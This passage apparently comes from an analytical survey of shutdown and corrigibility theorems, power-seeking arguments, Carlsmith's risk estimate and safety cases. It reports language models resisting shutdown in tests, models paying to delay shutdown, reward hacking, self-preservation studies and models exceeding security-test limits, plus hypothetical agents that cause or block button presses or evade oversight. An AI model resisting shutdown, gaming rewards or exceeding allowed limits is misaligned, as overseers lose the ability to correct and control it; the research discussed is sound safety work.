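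He does find that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their desires unchanged, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The effects can be small. In his illustration with three options, the agent takes the one that leaves least to chance about 38 per cent of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 per cent. The biases also don't fully match Bostrom's list, which includes cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. The bias towards unchanged desires is contested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

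Gallow also allows for agents that care about how an outcome comes about. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to stop calculating to disempower anyone. Models that attach value only to states or final outcomes can leave out such preferences. Tarsney accepts that no prediction can be certain, because an agent could have a strong aversion to seeking power. But he replies that if people know nothing about the agent's desires, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain.

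#### How much power, and over whom

Thorstad's "premise shifting" objection is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern shutdown, whereas the case for catastrophe needs agents that want to disempower humanity. An agent might resist shutdown so that it can keep saving whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture a link between resisting shutdown and taking resources from everyone else. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, so an agent that values its options may have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs.

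This objection succeeds against the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It has less force against the narrower claim that people could lose control. If people can't switch off a system they want to stop, they have lost some control over it, even if its only goal is to save whales. The theorems bear more directly on the narrower claim, though the doubts about random goals still apply.

One agent's power also needn't come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each would go along with anything the others suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. Even then, an agent may want some power without wanting all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every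 rival, since they may also care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

Tarsney finds the thesis most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The problem of comparing options then largely disappears, because such power serves almost every goal. An agent that maximises expected utility would find it tempting unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. If future AI agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will be risky and will often mean giving up things they want. The thesis is then of little use for predicting what they will do. The theorems don't establish which of these worlds to expect, since that depends on AI capabilities and competition.

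## Theorems about shutdown and correction

Designers don't pick an agent's goals at random, so even if most goals favour avoiding shutdown, designers could look for one that doesn't. Several theorems concern which designs are corrigible, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown. Some show only that a natural design fails, which is much weaker than showing that every design must fail.

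### Paying an agent to shut down

An agent that maximises expected utility has no preference about its off switch only if it expects exactly the same utility whether or not someone presses it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to arrange this equality. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
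2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The simplest design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work gives a utility of 10 and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent by giving up 1 unit of utility from its work. If shutdown gives 4, the agent's expected utility is 7 if it leaves the button alone and 8.5 if it makes a press less likely. If shutdown gives 20, its expected utility is 15 if it leaves the button alone and 18.9 if it makes a press more likely.

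Soares and colleagues prove a general result about agents that are rewarded for shutting down when a button is pressed. If the reward is too low, the agent will give something up to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will give something up to cause it. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

A payment of exactly 10 would remove both incentives here, but the right payment changes whenever the agent's prospects do. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique called utility indifference, developed by Stuart Armstrong. For each first action *a*, it adds a correction to the shutdown payment:

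*f*(*a*) = E[normal utility | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown utility | press, *a*]

E is the expected value. With this correction, the agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. It shuts down when told to and won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. But until someone presses the button, it acts exactly as if nobody ever will, which causes two new problems.

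The first concerns what the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would take slightly more effort. The agent won't make that effort, because if the machines keep running after the shutdown button is pressed, the shutdown utility falls but the correction rises to compensate.

The second problem is that the agent may press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction makes the expected utility given a press 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 from building the arm and 5 from watching, so it builds the arm.

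Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was harder. They left open whether any utility function could meet all five requirements. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructed a safety layer for utility maximisers and proved that it works in a large set of model worlds, provided nothing hostile is strong enough to break it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes training an agent to act, before any shutdown request, as if it could refuse one without penalty, but to accept the request when it comes. Because the agent plans as if it could always refuse, it has no reason to stop people from asking.

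### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an agent that would prefer to leave people able to switch it off. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off (for a utility of 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

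Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A person who always decides correctly will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

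A person who errs with probability *e* sometimes blocks the good action or allows the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.9(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1*e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*. This is more than 7, the value of acting at once, only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The robot tolerates less error as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only to someone who errs less than 2 per cent of the time. If it is certain, any chance of error makes it bypass the switch.

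Sometimes this is what people would want. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But it also means a robot may defer less as it learns more about what people want.

The theorem shows that an incentive to accept shutdown can arise naturally, but the result depends on the robot's model of what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses several scenarios to show that errors in this model can remove the incentive. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game. In the example above, suppose a programming mistake leaves out the possibility that the action is worth −20. The robot is then certain that the action is good and treats any attempt to stop it as human error, so the same mistake makes the robot dangerous and disables the safeguard. Carey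 therefore argues for designs that obey shutdown commands as long as, for example, one small verified module works, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

Soares and colleagues had made a similar point about uncertainty in 2015. An agent designed to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

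Other assumptions can fail too. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version of the game in which the person and the robot each know things the other doesn't. In some cases, the robot defers less when the person is better informed.

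### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with its off switch. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The first theorem states that an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause it if it prefers the opposite. This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

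- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

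This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent will often have one. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equal. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It can find 0 to 5 facts before it is shut down, whether early or late, and in either case it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each early outcome with each late one gives 36 pairs. Each early outcome can be exactly as good as at most one late outcome, so the agent has no preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one shutdown time to the other.

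The third theorem shows that an agent that is at least minimally patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later, will in some cases accept less now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. More patient agents will give up more. The theorem assumes that the agent has complete, transitive preferences that don't depend on the other options available, and that it cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. Suppose such an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it gets an extra day before shutdown if it finds nothing that day. It must then prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 facts today and shutting down. Whether it ever faces that choice depends on how easily it can influence the shutdown button.

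These are impossibility results for a limited class of agents. An agent that meets the conditions of the first theorem and has a preference about the button can't be relied on to leave it alone. The theorems don't rule out a safe agent that breaks one of the conditions, and Thornley wants designers to use the list of conditions to look for one. A quick review found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to break safely. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, overstates such findings when it says they show that a stop "cannot be assured from inside the agent". Its proposal for permissions and external controls needs only the weaker claim that nobody currently knows how to provide that assurance.

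#### Could an agent learn to leave the button alone?

The sixth condition looks like the easiest to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that method, and could still build a decoy button or persuade people not to press the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when the temptation is much greater than in training. These are reasonable doubts about current training methods, but they aren't part of the theorem.

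*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an urgent request is evidence to an agent that carrying on may be disastrous. If the agent cares about what people want, it also has a reason not to resist. Thorstad accepts that AI systems won't always do what people want, but says it is a much stronger claim that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

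He is right that the theorem doesn't justify that step. But his alternative relies on the agent caring about people's wishes or welfare, and people want an off switch partly in case the agent doesn't. An agent with an unrelated goal might treat the request only as a warning that someone is about to stop it.

Thorstad also discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 language models. The models were solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models how to shut themselves down, or why they should, the resistance disappeared. This suggests unclear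 instructions explain much of the behaviour, although these models date from 2025 and the task was harmless. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any recorded task into a shutdown test, which could show whether the results hold for other tasks.

### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Thornley himself proposes designing agents whose preferences violate completeness. Someone might have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none if the lawyer's salary rose by £100. They can't have valued the two careers exactly equally, because then the raise would have made them prefer law. Decision theorists call this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

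Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have such gaps between any two outcomes with different shutdown times. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if shutdown came at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix early and late shutdown.

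Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning that it maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each shutdown time is. For example, an agent might have a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It could spend time making the late shutdown 75 per cent likely, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. An ordinary maximiser would do this because its expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent wouldn't, because its work would score lower at either shutdown time.

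The proof has gaps that matter in practice. Neutrality doesn't determine whether an agent will delay shutdown when it can do so without giving anything up. POST also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't build other agents that resist shutdown, which was also a problem for utility indifference. Supporters of the proposal reply that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide that it was building agents that resist shutdown. These points make the danger less likely but don't rule it out.

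Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In one of his examples, an agent collecting coins on a grid has two moves, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. The longer run lets it collect more coins, but an agent trained to be neutral takes the short run half the time. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer run could offer any number of coins. Supporters reply that an agent can ignore the probability of each shutdown time and still do good work in whatever time it has. They haven't yet tested how useful such agents are overall.

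#### Experiments with neutral agents

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents on small grids. Each agent repeats the same task, and the DReST reward function lowers the reward for a run length each time the agent chooses it again. The best strategy is to vary the run length and do as well as possible within each run.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, extended the method to neural networks on grids and to four language models. Earlier results had partly reflected the order of the answer options, so they reran the language-model experiments with random orders. They trained each model on 2,048 written scenarios in which it chose when to shut down and how good its work would be. They then tested it on 500 different scenarios like the one with scores of 3 and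 9, in which it could accept worse work to make a late shutdown more likely. They also wrote 300 scenarios in which doing so raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points. The table shows how often each model paid to delay shutdown:

| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary training, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
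| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced the behaviour in every model, even though the training scenarios had no uncertainty about when shutdown would come. Two of the models fell below 50 per cent when the gain was small, so the effect wasn't just added randomness. The models still chose to influence shutdown at least 95 per cent of the time when that improved their work without giving anything up. But a fully neutral model would score 0 in every column, and all four gave something up to delay shutdown in most of the main scenarios. They were also choosing between written options, which is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real control over its shutdown.

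### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach is to make obedience outweigh any success at the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities of this kind, in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses large but finite weights instead. The agent has five objectives, in this order of priority:

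1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutdown gives no reward, some catastrophes give a positive reward, and tampering with the reward signal gives more than twice any genuine reward. The result depends mostly on these assumptions, since an agent that maximises the reward it receives will tamper. Nayebi's own design also adds its five objectives into one weighted total, so the result doesn't rule out every objective expressed as a single number. The design avoids the problem by rewarding obedience directly and by assuming that nothing overwrites the objectives.

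Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for approval in a single round of the off-switch game. Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20, and an irreversible step incurs the full penalty. Weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet the theorem's conditions. The agent loses 166 points by acting without approval and could gain at most 165 from truth, reversibility and the task combined. It therefore waits even for someone who is wrong half the time, although in the earlier example waiting for such a person is worth only 3.5 and acting at once is worth 7.

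Nayebi proves that neither the agent's obedience nor a good outcome implies the other. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi uses a theorem from *Human Control* (2023). The theorem requires that the overseer switch the agent off whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, and that shutdown itself do no harm on average.

#### Learned objectives and longer tasks

Real systems would have to learn these objectives from data, with some errors. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the size of these errors. The paper's abstract describes them as mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation, not just the average. That is much harder to achieve, because a low average error still allows large errors in some situations, which is also why a proxy with a low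 average error can be dangerous to optimise.

The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. It requires the safety margins between the objectives to exceed a threshold that rises with the discount rate *γ*. One margin is smaller than the fourth weight, *w*, while the threshold is more than 9*wγ*/(1 − *γ*), so the theorem can apply only if *γ* is below 0.1. Such an agent values each step less than a tenth as much as the one before and is far too short-sighted for most long tasks. Even then, the bound on failures grows very quickly. With *γ* at 0.05, the formula for ten rounds multiplies the error by more than 500 billion before allowing for the safety margins. Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests ways to measure each objective in language models, but reports no experiments in the main text.

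Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite the agent, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that might result, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof works like the one for HaltHarm. Like the other undecidability theorems, this impossibility result doesn't prevent anyone from building a safe agent.

Nayebi claims that a fast randomised check can decide whether an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps, meaning that it has no chance of a violation in those steps. This claim is too strong. Suppose an agent picks 100 random bits and misbehaves only if they solve a given logic puzzle. Deciding whether the agent has any chance of misbehaving means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this for every puzzle of this kind. If only one combination of bits works, even a billion trial runs would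 almost certainly miss it.

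## From a theorem to an estimate of risk

No theorem by itself gives the probability that people will lose control of a real system. A theorem and its linking premises have the form "if *A*, then *B*", which guarantees only that *B* is at least as likely as *A*. Suppose someone judges that a robot has a 30 per cent chance of meeting every condition under which it would disable its off switch, an estimate that the proof does not supply. It follows from the proof that the chance of the robot disabling the switch is at least 30 per cent. The chance is perhaps much higher, because the robot might also disable the switch by accident or for some other reason.

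That judgement usually covers several premises. If three of them each have a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34 per cent. A theorem that counts goals doesn't establish how likely training is to produce each one. Someone who thinks that training strongly favours obedient goals can accept Krakovna and Kramar's proof that at least 3 goals in 4 lead an agent to avoid shutdown, and still put the chance that a trained agent will do so at 5 per cent.

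### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith took the argument all the way to a number. He wrote the first version in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, military strategy or hacking), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith asked how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

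| Premise | 2021 figure | Theorems that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | None |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Those on proxies, testing, power-seeking and shutdown |
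| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Those on power-seeking |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | None directly |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the individual premises.

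Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about technology and markets, and premise 6 is mostly a judgement about what would be valuable. Premise 5 depends on how people respond. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humans losing power. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would take resources from everyone else, so their theorems don't establish premise 5.

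That leaves premises 3 and 4. Thorstad notes that the leading arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence, though he denies that the theorems establish it in a strong enough form. The impossibility results also fit premise 3 poorly, because they mostly concern guarantees that cover every program or every situation. Carlsmith agrees that it would be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power improperly in any situation. But premise 3 covers only the situations a deployed system would actually meet, and he found that much harder to judge, because developers can limit what a system can do and where they use it. The premise also compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, and a proof that no method works in every case doesn't settle that comparison.

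### Changing two of the figures

Suppose a reader finds the theorems about proxies and power-seeking persuasive and raises premise 3 from 40 to 80 per cent and premise 4 from 65 to 90. The product rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. A reader who sides with Thorstad might choose 10 and 30 per cent, which gives about 0.6 per cent. The two estimates differ by a factor of 24, even though the readers agree on every theorem and on the other four premises.

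Proving premises 3 and 4 would raise Carlsmith's estimate to only about 20 per cent, the product of the other four figures. Events can also raise the estimate. A reader who thinks that premises 1 and 2 have already come true, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, arrives at about 10 per cent.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he entered low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may push his estimate up.

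#### Does multiplying many stages bias the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this kind of estimate the "multiple stage fallacy". One worry is that people don't adjust enough for the earlier premises when judging later ones. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and each of three premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 20 per cent chance if it is easy. Each premise on its own has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But the chance that all three are true is 26 per cent, because each true premise makes it more likely that alignment is hard. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, so they should already allow for this, but it is difficult to imagine a world in which four alarming things have happened and then judge the next one afresh.

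People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer argument gets a lower total. Six premises at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, and twelve give 28 per cent. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepts that last point and treats his product as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. To test for the other biases, he condensed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is again about 5 per cent. He admits that this check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also argues that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that the faults of multiplying probabilities don't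 make any other method better.

This bias can raise or lower the estimate, depending on which outcome someone divides into stages. If people stay safe only when five things all go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is 41 per cent. The objection is therefore a good reason to divide the problem in several ways and compare the answers, but it doesn't show that the true risk is higher than Carlsmith's estimate.

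### What experiments add

Experiments can test some of the premises that no theorem covers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as separate claims that evidence can support or undermine, such as that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Uuk and colleagues went further in October 2026 and graded the evidence itself. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control. Three of the team independently judged each study on three kinds of validity:

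- Construct validity: does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
- Content validity: does it cover the whole property or just one part?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

A study that failed on any of these counted as "speculative". One with mostly doubtful marks counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly good marks as strong evidence. The team then repeated the exercise with stricter and more lenient standards:

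| Property | Studies | Verdict | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
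| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies covered more than one property. The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Carlsmith combined his premises into one estimate, but Uuk and colleagues didn't do this with their eight verdicts because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

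No study earned a good mark for external validity. In one study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal. A model that acted harmfully may have had a drive to preserve itself, or it may have been solving the problem it was given. In a study of reward hacking, models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. These results show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

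The evidence covers models only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that weak results don't disconfirm the theoretical arguments, because the predicted behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. That is right, but negative results should still make those arguments at least slightly less credible if positive results would make them more so. The team also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive findings.

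Since then, developers and evaluators have published reports of real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describe models that went beyond the intended limits of a security test and affected outside organisations. Because the effects were real, these cases partly answer the complaint that the evidence comes only from artificial settings. They don't establish why the models acted as they did, and their effects were far smaller than the trillion-dollar harm in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

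### Safety cases

Developers have no proof that a model is safe and no agreed probability that it isn't, but they still have to decide whether to use it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so it doesn't have to rule out every conceivable failure. The argument might be that the model isn't capable of causing a particular harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

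Anthropic has published arguments of this type about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims about misalignment in words such as "unlikely", "low" and "likely to be mitigated". The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Much of the case depends on this claim, because a clean record, like a good result on a behavioural test, is good evidence only if misbehaviour would probably have shown up.

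A risk estimate can change as evidence arrives. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

#### METR's review

Outsiders can also accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't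 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

How long a low estimate of risk stays accurate depends on why it is low. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model be misaligned (10 per cent), be capable of causing it (5 per cent) and escape the safeguards (20 per cent), with each figure conditional on the ones before. The risk is 0.1 per cent. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 per cent even if alignment and safeguards are as good as before. It may well rise further, since a more capable model is also likely to be better at evading safeguards.

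METR has drawn similar distinctions about a different danger, AI systems automating AI research. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this subject. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

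### What a theorem can change

A theorem can show that a safety case relies on something impossible. If a developer claimed to have a verifier that approves every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always finishes, reviewers could reject the claim without inspecting the verifier. But they couldn't conclude from this that the developer's system was dangerous. If they had put the risk at 2 per cent because of the verifier, and would have put it at 6 per cent without it, they should raise their estimate to 6 per cent, a figure based entirely on their other evidence.

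More often, a theorem shifts the burden of evidence. If a developer argues that a system is aligned because it passed every test, reviewers can use Santos-Grueiro's theorem to ask why a system with different aims would have failed any of them. If the developer argues that the system has a harmless goal and so no reason to resist shutdown, reviewers can check the conditions in Thornley's theorems. The developer may have good answers, perhaps based on how the system was trained or its limited access to the outside world. How much evidence is enough is still a decision about acceptable risk, and requiring proof that a system is controllable is a very strict standard.

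Proofs can also support a safety case. If engineers prove that a small shutdown module always sends the command to cut the power when it receives a signal, reviewers don't have to estimate how often bugs in its code would stop it from sending that command. They still have to estimate the chances that the hardware will fail, that nobody will send the signal in time, and that the AI will by then be running somewhere else.

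## How claims change between paper and press

Reviewers of a safety case can read a theorem and its conditions, but most other people learn about it from a press release or news story that summarizes the argument in a sentence or two. The words these summaries leave out are often short ones, such as "every", "arbitrary" and "total", and without them readers can mistake a worst-case result for a forecast.

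### From "undecidable" to "not possible to control"

The clearest example is the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. As CSER notes, versions of the paper had existed since at least 2016, but it drew a lot of press attention only after a journal published it in January 2021. The wording changed at almost every stage:

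| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Preprint abstract, 2016 | "such containment" is impossible in principle |
| Journal abstract, 2021 | "total containment" is impossible in principle |
| Theorem | "The harming problem is undecidable" |
| Explanation of the corollary | no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the problem |
| Press release, 11 January 2021 | "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI" |
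| News headline | "New Study Says 'No'" |
| Alfonseca's email to the reporter | "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all" |
| CSER's reply, 25 February 2021 | people can still reason about the safety of "individual computer programs" |

Between 2016 and 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues made their abstract more careful by limiting its claim to "total" containment. This matters because people might contain a system well enough without containing it totally. But they kept the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which has no such qualification.

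The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Computer Scientists* (2021), went further by replacing "containment" with "control". In the paper, containment is a strategy that blocks every harmful run of a program and allows every harmless one. Control in the ordinary sense is much looser and includes limiting what a machine can reach, so a proof that control is impossible would have to rule out isolation too. The release describes cutting a superintelligence off from the internet and all other devices, and its only objection is that this would make the superintelligence less useful.

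The release also omits the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and the paper's remark that approximate methods might make errors as rare as one likes. It states the result accurately only in the eighth of its nine paragraphs. Even there, it has "an AI" where the paper has "an arbitrary instance", so a reader could take it to mean that no algorithm can determine whether any particular AI is harmful. The Max Planck Society published the same text under the subheading "algorithms cannot contain a harmful artificial intelligence".

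In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, tried to explain the proof by saying that an algorithm that commands an AI not to destroy the world "could inadvertently halt its own operations", and that people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, where the trouble is that a check might never finish. Operators could also avoid the problem he describes by keeping the AI switched off until the check gives a clear answer.

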